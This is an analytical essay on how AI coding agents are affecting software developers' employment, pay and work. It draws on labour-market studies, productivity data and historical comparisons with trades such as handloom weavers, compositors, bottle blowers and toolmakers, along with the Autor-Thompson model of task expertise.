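The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. A tenfold increase can also be harder at longer horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used results for 26 models on 228 tasks, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

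Benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Agents have nevertheless finished some large jobs. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub, a company that hosts code for developers, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in 2026. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. He or she put the AI bill at about $120,000, less than the median American developer earns in a year, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year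 or two. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an even faster case, in which one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days.

AI agents are unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs, because the old program already shows what the new one should do and developers can compare the two automatically. Most software work starts without an existing program to copy.

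### Coders' employment after ChatGPT

The broadest official evidence on jobs comes from two Federal Reserve Board economists. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to track "coders", workers in occupations where programming is an important skill. Coders include programmers, software developers, web developers and database administrators, and make up about 3.7 percent of American employment. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows how fast the number of coders grew before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

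| Where coders work | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Industries where over 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | –0.1% |
| All other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Employment of coders used to grow almost four times as fast as private employment. By early 2026 it was still growing, but slowly, and in the industries that use coders most it had stopped growing.

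Coders' employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before it, even after Crane and Soto adjusted for slumps in the industries where coders work. About a third of coders are in computer services, where firms mostly write software for other companies under contract. To make the adjustment, Crane and Soto calculated how coders' employment would have changed if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. This assumes that a slump leaves an industry's mix of jobs unchanged, so that a firm losing a tenth of its business would cut about a tenth of its coders and a tenth of its other staff. Over the roughly three years to early 2026, the slower growth adds up to around 9 percent fewer coders than there would otherwise have been. Employers presumably never created many of the missing jobs, as with American translators after 2010.

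The adjustment removes the effects of problems that affect a whole industry, but not those that affect coders in particular. If companies hired too many developers in the boom of 2021, they would later have reduced developers' share of their staff with or without AI. A tax change may have had the same effect. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they incurred it, which made developers more expensive relative to other employees. When Crane and Soto leave out 2022 and 2023, the number of coding jobs in the most coder-heavy industries grows by about 2 percent a year after ChatGPT's release instead of staying flat, but this is still 4 percentage points slower than before.

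Evidence from job advertisements is mixed. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that American software listings had risen 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related jobs. A month later, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) concluded that demand for engineers had stalled. His data cover openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and hires in the United States. Both reports could be right if the recovery came from employers other than technology companies. That would fit the slower but continuing growth that Crane and Soto found outside the coder-heavy industries.

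A job advertisement is also weaker evidence of hiring than it used to be. Wiles and Horton (2025) suggest that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs while being less intent on filling them.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Tech Times UK's other headline figure, a 20 percent fall in young developers' employment, probably comes from payroll research at Stanford University. That research has become the main source for the claim that AI is eliminating entry-level office jobs.

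For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same employers every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These employers had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do. Software development is among the most exposed occupations.

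Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, employment of people the same age rose by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate, compared with 15 percent lower in July 2025. Older workers saw no comparable decline. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

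The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young people left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs.

The effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to Claude and whether they hand the task over or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers declined in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. They found no similar decline in occupations where people mostly work with the model, and employment of workers over 40 grew somewhat faster there.

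Rising interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation. They began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates lead companies to hire less, which particularly affects people looking for their first job. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates hardly changes the estimate, but the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and then begun to fall.

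To test the effects of the technology boom and the tax change, the researchers left out all computer occupations and, in another version, all technology firms. The results barely changed. This test is convincing for office work in general, since neither the boom nor the tax rule explains a decline among young customer service workers, but less so for software, because a sample without developers cannot show why companies hired fewer young ones. AI, the end of the boom and the tax change may all have contributed, and nobody has separated their effects.

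Differences in education are harder to rule out as an explanation. More exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, and graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed falls from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it falls from 19 to 6, a gap that could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, may have made life harder for young graduates. But AI may also be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

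Exposed occupations had also been losing ground since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Their relative position rose by 13 points during the pandemic boom and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain. The other 17, which came mostly after ChatGPT's release, took young workers in these jobs below their 2018 and 2019 position.

ADP's clients also don't perfectly represent the country. The American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely within professional, information and financial services, which include most software work, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators, not proof that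 AI caused the decline.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so at least part of the decline must have another cause.

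### Layoffs and the reasons companies give

Several technology companies have blamed AI for large layoffs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined these announcements in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and found other explanations each time. Block, a payments company, cited smaller teams working with AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an investor had campaigned for lower costs. When the press linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit to its new deals with AI companies, the chief executive denied that AI played any part.

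Layoff notices in New York State provide a rough check on what companies say about AI. Since March 2025, companies filing notice of a mass layoff there have had to state whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none said it was. By late May 2026, one company had, the coffee company Nespresso, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers. The true number is probably higher, since companies may have reasons to avoid admitting this on an official form. But when a company boasts about AI to investors and doesn't report it as a cause of layoffs, there is good reason to doubt what it told investors.

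Layoff counts would miss most of the effect that the payroll data suggest, since a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives in many industries, cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, only 2 percent reported large staff cuts because of AI they were already using, while 21 percent reported large cuts in anticipation of what AI would do. So companies can cut jobs before AI can replace anyone, and may have to hire again if AI does less than they expected.

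### Pay

Pay has changed much less than hiring. In 2024 the median developer still earned more than two and a half times as much as the typical American worker. In the payroll data, base pay after inflation has changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and for younger and older workers.

Such averages can hide a fall in pay, because they cover only people who have jobs. Suppose a company employs 40 junior developers at $90,000 and 60 senior ones at $150,000. The average is $126,000. If the company stops hiring beginners and the number of juniors falls to 20, the average rises 7 percent to $135,000, although nobody has had a raise. Even if the company also cut every senior salary by 3 percent, the average would be 4 percent higher than at the start.

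Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with this by looking separately at people who stayed with one employer and people who had just started. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, for both young and old, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Starting pay for young new hires was not clearly related to exposure, while older new hires did slightly better in exposed jobs than elsewhere. Experienced developers who change employers may therefore be gaining a little while those who stay lose a little.

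Young software developers are an exception. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. A shortage of young developers could explain this, but so could employers cutting back mainly on the lowest-paid beginners, as in the example. The second explanation seems more likely because employment of young people was falling in jobs exposed to AI.

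Base pay also leaves out bonuses and company shares, which are largest in well-paid occupations like software. A company that wants to spend less on developers can grant fewer shares without changing anyone's salary, and these records would not show the cut. The records contain little data on freelancers or very small start-ups, and none on what people who failed to get a first software job earn instead.

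Pay may be slow to react. Employers rarely cut salaries outright, and toolmakers' pay premium took about twenty years to shrink by half. Software base pay has been steady for three and a half years, a short period by comparison.

### More code, little more software

If AI makes developers much more productive, companies should be getting more software, or the same amount from fewer people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for both effects at 718 firms. Their data cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and come from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers follow their engineering teams' work. The firms adopted AI at different times, partly for reasons such as slow legal or security approval, so they could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it or never did.

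| After a firm adopted | Lines of code | Saved changes | Submissions for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | up 12% (could be chance) | up 9% | up 5% (could be chance) |
| Coding agents | up 30% | up 20% | up 23% |

The amount of finished work did not keep pace. Chen and Stratton found that teams' increases in completed tasks and whole projects were too small to distinguish from zero. For agents, they could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. As far as they could tell from the task descriptions, the tasks had not become larger either.

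Review held up the extra code. At most companies, another developer reads new code before it goes into the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for changes. A team that writes 30 percent more code but can review only as much as before will eventually deliver no more than before.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on jobs. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in adopting firms' total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent. They could therefore have missed a loss as large as the 9 percent implied by Crane and Soto's figures. Their method would also miss any change that affected adopters and non-adopters equally, such as companies everywhere hiring fewer developers because they expected AI to replace them.

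Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same bottleneck more broadly. They say developers decide what to build, write it, and then deliver it, which includes testing the software and answering for what goes wrong. AI has sped up the writing. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. That increase in code is far larger than the 30 percent that Chen and Stratton found, probably because Chen and Stratton's figure averages over everyone in a firm, including people who barely use the tools. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work. In both studies, though, much of the gain disappeared before the software reached a customer.

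### Will deciding and delivering resist automation?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that better models will not change this much. Writing code was never the slow part, they say, so even instant and perfect coding would make little difference. They cite a review of earlier research in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study. The conclusion depends heavily on which end of that range is right. If nothing else about the job changed, output per developer would rise as follows once coding took no time at all:

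| Share of time spent coding | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| 9% | 10% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 61% | 156% |

A 10 percent rise in developers' productivity would hardly affect employment. After a 156 percent rise, two developers could do the work of five, and all five would keep their jobs only if customers bought far more software.

In their view, deciding what to build is hard to automate because it requires knowledge of users, markets, company priorities and sometimes regulation. They accept that AI will make more of these decisions over time. But once any company can leave a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives anyone an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. Delivery stays with people because someone has to be accountable, and societies can keep it that way by law, much as some courts accept only translations signed by a human expert.

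Later tests support the part about judgement, at least for now. METR's update of November 2026 included tasks without a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a program either runs or fails but hard when it takes a year to learn whether an idea was good.

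But Narayanan and Kapoor claim that deciding and delivering resist automation for reasons other than the models' limits, and today's models failing a test cannot confirm that claim. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. The evidence on bottlenecks lags behind the technology. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, and at METR's rate of doubling, time horizons would have more than quadrupled between then and late November.

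AI companies may already be getting more from these tools than ordinary firms. Newsroom America reported that METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. That would be a much larger gain than 30 percent more releases. The finding is hard for outsiders to assess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's staff also know the tools unusually well, and few software companies resemble a research laboratory.

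Even if people keep making the decisions, employers may need fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, whose machine does the heavy lifting. One crane operator moves more than a gang of labourers could, so building sites have few operators. The people who decide may not be engineers, either. In Rachitsky's report on hiring, product managers, who choose what a product should do, were doing best of the occupations covered, while demand for engineers had levelled off.

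Narayanan and Kapoor argue that cheaper software will lead people to buy much more of it. Boston University's Technology and Policy Research Initiative (TPRI 2026) agrees, adding that better tools also improve quality and make new products possible, and that in the past demand grew enough to employ more developers. The slower growth since 2022 is weak evidence against this, because companies have hardly had a chance to test it. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, AI had not yet produced much more software, so its cost cannot have fallen far, and customers had little reason to buy more. New products also take time to develop, as Crane and Soto note, so any extra demand would probably arrive later than the first savings in labour.

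### Reviewing instead of writing

Developers' daily work has changed faster than their pay. Many now spend much of the day instructing AI agents and checking the results. Simon Willison, a well-known developer who writes about AI, reported that supervising agents left him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m., and Narayanan and Kapoor report the same experience. Linotype operators complained similarly about working at machine speed, but they got a shorter workday in return.

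SWE-chat, a collection of recorded coding sessions with AI agents, suggests why the work is tiring. Developers kept only 44 percent of the code that agents produced, and a reviewer who expects to reject more than half of the code has to read it closely. Changes that developers accepted with little supervision introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. Developers also asked agents to explain existing code more often than to write new code (19 percent of requests versus 13 percent). The sessions came from volunteers working on open-source projects, so other developers may have different habits.

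Whether this counts as a loss of status depends on who controls the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish "vibe coding", in which someone tells an agent what to make and never looks at the code, from "agentic engineering", in which a developer directs the agent, understands the result and answers for it. They believe most professionals work in the second way. These developers still decide how to do the job, like the machinists at Kongsberg who could edit their machines' programs, but they may have less choice about whether to use an agent. Rachitsky lists AI skills among the things technology employers now expect of everyone. He also found that the share of jobs offering remote work was at a record low, so developers are losing some freedom over where they work, though AI may have little to do with that.

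At Block, some employees felt that managers had imposed AI on them. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that the company had "shoved AI down everyone's throats" and that she had seen very limited productivity gains. She quit even though Block offered her a 75 percent raise to stay. Few developers could afford to do the same. Most such accounts come from people prominent enough to have an audience or secure enough to complain in public. Beginners, who have lost the most, appear in these accounts mainly as people companies no longer hire.

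## When a skilled occupation keeps or loses its pay

Since 2022, software developers' pay has held steady while employers have hired fewer beginners. Pay in several older trades also looked secure for some years, but what happened afterward varied greatly from trade to trade.

| Trade | What changed | Who could do the remaining work | Demand | Limits on entry | Speed | Pay | Jobs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
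| Cotton handloom weavers, 1806–50 | Power looms took over weaving, mostly after 1820 | Almost anyone | Grew fast | Almost none | Pay fell within 15 years, jobs within the next 30 | Down 59% by 1820 | Up to 240,000, then down to 40,000 | Lost independence |
| Compositors with the Linotype, 1886–1904 | Machine set and spaced the type | Trained printers | Newspapers added pages | Apprenticeship, union | About 15 years | Hourly pay up about 20% | Brief losses, then recovery | Kept, with a shorter day |
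| Bottle blowers, 1905–24 | Machine gathered and blew the glass | Labourers | Doubled, then fell back | Apprenticeship, union | About 12 years | Down by over half relative to other trades | Hand blowers down from 9,000 to 1,000 | Lost |
| New York newspaper compositors, from 1962 | Computers took over spacing and line breaks | Typists and reporters | Several papers closed | Union veto until 1974 | Delayed for a decade, then a few years | Guaranteed for those on the list | Nearly all gone | Lost |
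| US machinists, from 1952 | Programs steered the cutter | Varied by employer | Unclear | Unions in many plants | Several decades | Premium down from 25% to 6% (1983–2002) | Fell where the machines spread | Varied by plant |
| US toolmakers, 2002–25 | Customers and orders moved abroad, software guided the cutting | Toolmakers in many countries | Hardly responded to price | Five years' training | Over 20 years | Premium roughly halved | Down 46% | Mostly kept control of the work |
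| US translators and interpreters, 2010–25 | Software wrote first drafts | Translators, or cheaper post-editors where errors mattered less | Grew until about 2023 | Few outside the courts | About 15 years | Premium down from 25% to 18% (2016–25) | Grew, then fell 6% after 2023 | Lower for post-editors |
| US programmers, 1954–2022 | Compilers wrote the machine instructions | Programmers | Grew very fast | None | Several waves over decades | Premium kept | From 100,000 to about 1.7 million, with developers and testers | High, with less autonomy |

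Bottle blowers and the compositors of the 1890s both had strong unions and long apprenticeships, yet the blowers lost their trade and the compositors' pay rose. Weavers and programmers both worked in booming industries that anyone could enter, but weavers' pay collapsed and programmers' stayed high. In both comparisons, the workers who did well were those whose training employers still needed after the new technology arrived. Plain weaving took little practice to learn, while writing a working program remained hard even with a compiler.

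### How losing a task can raise pay

Autor and Thompson built a model around this difference. In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks that the same person has to do. Professionals who travel for work, for example, usually file their own expense claims, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Some tasks take more training than others, and someone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones. The hardest task that still needs a person therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

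If software takes over an easy task, workers spend the time they save on harder ones. Each of them produces more, and people without the training still can't compete with them, so their pay rises. If the software takes over the hardest task instead, each worker also produces more, but people without the training can now do the work. Newcomers enter, pay falls and the number of jobs grows.

In the formal version, each occupation has a number φ, between 0 and 1, for the difficulty of its hardest task, and each worker has a number e for the hardest task they can do. Machines can do every task that requires training, up to a difficulty I that rises over time. Only workers whose e is at least φ can do the job until I reaches φ. Then anyone can, because the remaining tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, take no training. By assumption, machines never do those tasks. Pay in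 the occupation rises as I approaches φ, then drops at once to the common wage for untrained work.

Pay can drop before machines do most of the job. An occupation contains φ + θ(1 − φ) units of tasks, where θ sets the amount of untrained work. Autor and Thompson use θ = 1.5 in their illustrations, so an occupation with φ = 0.6 has 1.2 units of tasks. Its pay rises until machines do 0.6 units, or half of the total, and then it loses its premium.

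### A test on 303 occupations

To test the model, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to measure how much expertise each task requires. Specialists have their own words for things that other people rarely discuss, so a description full of rare words from a single field probably describes expert work. The researchers scored each word with an index, based on 60,000 samples of school and college reading, of how common the word is and how widely it is spread across subjects. "Luminance" is about a thousand times rarer than "color". They averaged the word scores within each task, then the task scores within each occupation. Because some everyday words, such as "mop", are rare in print, they also adjusted the scores using a list of words that most fourth-graders know.

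The expertise scores predict occupational pay reasonably well. An occupation scoring one standard deviation higher paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and 36 percent more in 2018. Among managers, though, higher scores went with slightly lower pay, probably because their job descriptions consist of vague, ordinary phrases about planning and efficiency.

Autor and Thompson then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations, using software that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. This let them sort tasks into those that had disappeared, remained or been added. File clerks, for example, had stopped punching cards and started entering data into computers. They used pay and employment figures for the same occupations from 1980 and 2018.

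The results mostly agree with the model. In occupations whose expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation per decade, pay grew about 1.8 percent faster per decade and employment about 5 percent slower than in similar occupations. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks had about 3 percent more pay growth and 14 percent more job growth.

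However, these averages predict little about any single occupation. Changes in expertise alone account for only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth.

A stricter test used routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and so were the easiest for computers to take over. They made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two thirds of those that later disappeared. The researchers calculated how each occupation's expertise score would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Pay grew faster where the predicted score went up and slower where it went down. Employment changed as the model predicts only after the researchers left out four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators, lathe and milling machine operators, textile machine operators, and office machine operators.

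Leaving those four occupations out makes sense for testing the model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some work machines can't do. But they are probably the ones most like handloom weaving and bottle blowing, so the model is weakest for the kind of collapse that worries skilled workers most.

### Bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks

Autor and Thompson's main example is the pair of office jobs from the opening section, accounting (or bookkeeping) clerks and inventory (or stock) clerks. Hourly pay is adjusted for inflation:

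| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Stock clerks earned 9 percent more than bookkeeping clerks in 1980 but 32 percent less in 2018. Computers took over much of both jobs. In bookkeeping, they recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, which left clerks with the problems that took training to solve. In stockrooms, they compiled inventories and calculated prices, which left stock clerks to count, weigh and shelve the goods.

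Saturated demand is another possible explanation for the bookkeeping figures. A company needs only so much bookkeeping, so once software had made each clerk faster, it may have needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson call this a plausible alternative, but it can't happen in their model because they assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above one. The size of the job loss favours saturation. In their model, an occupation that loses only easy tasks keeps the same number of workers and shrinks only relative to occupations that have opened up to newcomers, but the number of bookkeeping clerks fell by almost a third.

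Saturated demand by itself should have lowered bookkeeping clerks' pay, but average pay could have risen if employers mostly let the least skilled clerks go. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who held each job from changes in what similar workers earned. They found signs of both but could not confidently measure how much each contributed. The pay of a clerk who kept the same job throughout may therefore have risen much less than average pay, which rose 39 percent.

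Average pay for stock clerks could also have fallen because the newcomers were less experienced. A 13 percent fall in pay seems too small to explain why employers wanted nearly three times as many stock clerks, and businesses presumably also had more goods to store and ship. The pair illustrates the model well, but the figures would look much the same if demand and changes in the workforce had caused much of the shift in pay and employment.

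### The worldwide fall in craft pay

*Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2020) covers factories in most of the world from the 1950s onward. The wage data come from the International Labour Organization, which asks national statistical offices each year what people earn in narrowly defined jobs. Kunst compared machine operators and labourers with craft workers, such as cabinetmakers, machine compositors and the fixers who set up and repair looms.

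In 86 countries, craft workers earned on average about 37 percent more than other production workers in the 1950s but only 9 percent more in the 2000s. The premium fell in both rich and poor countries. Machine compositors earned about 19 percent more than press operators in 1953 and about 3 percent less by 2008, according to trends fitted to data from 156 countries.

As craft pay fell, factories employed fewer craft workers relative to everyone else. In 44 countries with both early and late surveys, there were on average 4.9 craft workers for each other production worker in the mid-1970s and 1.4 around 2009. If pay had fallen because more people were learning crafts, that ratio should have risen. Kunst concludes that demand for craft skill fell because machines took over the work. Craft workers' relative pay and share of jobs fell as the value of machinery and other capital per worker rose,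 and Kunst estimates that this increase can account for more than half of each decline. The estimate is based on a correlation, though, and countries that were buying machinery were also changing in other ways.

The craft workers Kunst studied lost both pay and jobs, whereas Autor and Thompson predict that an occupation will gain jobs when it loses its expert tasks. Job titles probably explain much of this conflict. When a machine makes craft knowledge unnecessary, employers often hire people under a different title to run it. Labourers tended the Owens bottle machine, for example, and nobody counted them as glass blowers. An occupation can therefore lose both pay and jobs even if plenty of people are still employed making the product.

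Running the machines did not replace craft work as a well-paid skill. Compared with workers outside manufacturing, craft workers' pay fell by 8 to 10 percent between the 1950s and the 2000s, and the pay of other production workers did not clearly rise. Braverman had predicted this in 1974, expecting the new skilled work to go to engineers and managers.

### Losing rent as well as demand

Autor and Thompson's model has no unions or bargaining, so skilled workers earn more only because their expertise is scarce. Compositors and bottle blowers probably also earned some rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that employers automate high-rent jobs first. They estimate that American groups exposed to automation between 1980 and 2016 lost pay relative to other workers, and that the loss of rents explains about a fifth of the decline. Lower demand for their labour explains most of the rest.

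The losses were largest for people between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within their group. The lowest-paid had no rent (pay above what they could earn elsewhere) to lose, and some of the very best-paid jobs may have been impossible to automate. The toolmakers' figures look similar in that the best-paid lost the most.

Automation driven by rent can also be wasteful. In the earlier example, an employer saved $3 an hour by replacing a $27 worker, who could have earned only $20 elsewhere, with a $24 machine. The economy loses $4 an hour, because it spends $24 on a machine to free a worker who now produces only $20 worth of output. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that such losses cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation in these years. So a company's profit from replacing skilled workers doesn't show that the machine does the work at a lower cost to the economy.

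### Two centuries of patents

An occupation's pay also depends on whether machines take over a little of every task or all of a few tasks. In *Technology and Labor Markets* (2025), Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues measured this with American patents and censuses going back to 1850. They had a language model describe the tasks of each census occupation in each decade, then compared the descriptions with the text of new patents. They counted a task as exposed to technology if its description closely resembled a patent from the same period.

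Employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over the next decade in occupations with one standard deviation more exposure. At the same average exposure, it grew 6 to 7 points more if the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend their time on their other tasks. For example, software that files an economist's expenses gives the economist more time for economics, whereas an automatic telephone exchange left switchboard operators with almost nothing to do.

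This pattern concerns employment, and it hardly appears between 1880 and 1920, the period of the Linotype and the Owens machine. Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including inconsistent census categories and mass immigration. They also report that in those years the wages of the men who gathered and blew window glass fell by 40 percent after a machine began to draw the glass in large cylinders.

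The study also separates manual, mental and interpersonal tasks. For manual tasks, exposure to new technology was associated with job losses throughout the period. For mental tasks, it was associated with job growth until the 1960s and with job losses after that, when computers began to take over the work itself. For interpersonal tasks, it had no consistent effect.

Liu and colleagues then simulated the effect of AI over the next five to ten years. In the simulation, demand for well-paid jobs that need more education falls relative to demand for other jobs, which reverses the twentieth-century trend. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) adds that jobs needing an average level of education would lose the most. These results depend on the assumption that AI takes over mental tasks that need little experience. Because the results are relative, white-collar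 employment could still grow, but more slowly than other employment.

### Four conditions

Under the wage formula from the opening section, pay stays level if the number of able workers, L, changes in proportion to A·a^(1−e), where A is the size of the market, a the labour per unit and e the elasticity of demand. Pay falls if L grows faster than that. Suppose a machine halves the labour in each unit. With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of able workers can grow by 41 percent before pay falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, it has to shrink by 29 percent to keep pay level. If the market has also grown by half for other reasons, the number of able workers can grow by 112 percent before pay falls in the elastic case and by 6 percent in the inelastic one.

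Pay is most secure when the remaining work still requires the trade's training, because L then grows slowly. Linotype operators needed almost everything a hand compositor knew, and their hourly pay rose. Toolmakers are an exception, because their work still requires long training but American customers could buy from trained toolmakers abroad. L therefore has to include everyone a customer can buy from, in any country.

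Growing demand has protected jobs better than pay. Programmers kept both as the market for software expanded. But after 2010 American translators' real pay fell while their numbers grew, and the same had happened much more severely to the cotton weavers. Demand raises pay only if it grows faster than the supply of workers can. Pay can also hold up while jobs disappear, as it did for the stonecutters who stayed in the trade after the planing machine arrived.

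An entry barrier helps protect a trade's pay if customers have no legal or practical way around it, as with certified court interpreters in the United States. The bottle blowers' barrier was at least as strong, but it only controlled who could blow glass, and manufacturers got around it by buying a machine that needed no blowers. A barrier that raises pay above the competitive level encourages automation, which partly undermines the protection. A trade can also do well without any barrier, as programmers have.

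Slow change is easier on workers already in an occupation, but it doesn't necessarily preserve their pay premium. Machinists had decades to adjust to computer-controlled tools, and their premium still shrank by three quarters between 1983 and 2002. The Linotype spread much faster, during a depression, yet compositors' hourly pay rose. Speed matters most for people in mid-career, who have little time to earn back the cost of retraining.

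None of these conditions reliably protected status. New York's printers lost status even though they had secured their wages for life in 1974. American toolmakers mostly kept control of how they worked, despite losing much of their pay premium.

A pattern is easy to find after the fact with seven trades and four conditions. The larger studies support the importance of training and, less directly, of demand. The evidence on entry barriers and speed comes mainly from individual trades, so it deserves less confidence.

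### Software under three assumptions

What happens to developers depends on which tasks AI takes over, how many people can do the remaining tasks and how much more software customers will buy. Nobody knows these figures, so the table uses invented ones in the formula to show how much the result changes with them.

| What AI takes over | Output per developer | People able to do the rest | Pay if elasticity is 2 | Pay if elasticity is 0.5 |
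|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simpler tasks | 2 times | down 20% | up 58% | down 22% |
| The expert tasks | 2 times | 3 times | down 18% | down 94% |
| Nearly all tasks | 20 times | unchanged | up 347% | down 95% |

As in the opening section's example, very large pay cuts would mostly turn into job losses.

If AI takes over the simpler tasks, such as routine code and tests, developers keep the design, the hardest debugging and the final review. Like the bookkeeping clerks, experienced developers would then earn more, but there would be fewer jobs for them. Beginners would lose most, because employers hire them largely for simple tasks. Since 2022, pay has held steady and employers have hired fewer young developers. This fits the assumption, but an ordinary slump after a hiring boom would look much the same.

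Even in this case, developers' pay falls if customers don't want much more software. Autor and Thompson's model can't show that outcome because of the elasticity they assume. They also treat the supply of expertise as fixed, but developers learn the hard tasks partly by doing the simple ones. If companies hire too few beginners for long enough, experts will become scarcer than the model implies, as happened with toolmakers.

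If AI takes over the expert tasks of choosing the method, dividing up a large system and finding faults, people would describe what they want and check that the result seems to work. Far more people could do that, including many in countries with lower wages. Developers' pay would move towards that of other office workers, as it has for translators who do low-paid post-editing. The number of people who produce software might well grow, but if Kunst's craft workers are a guide, many of them would have other job titles, and the official count of developers could fall.

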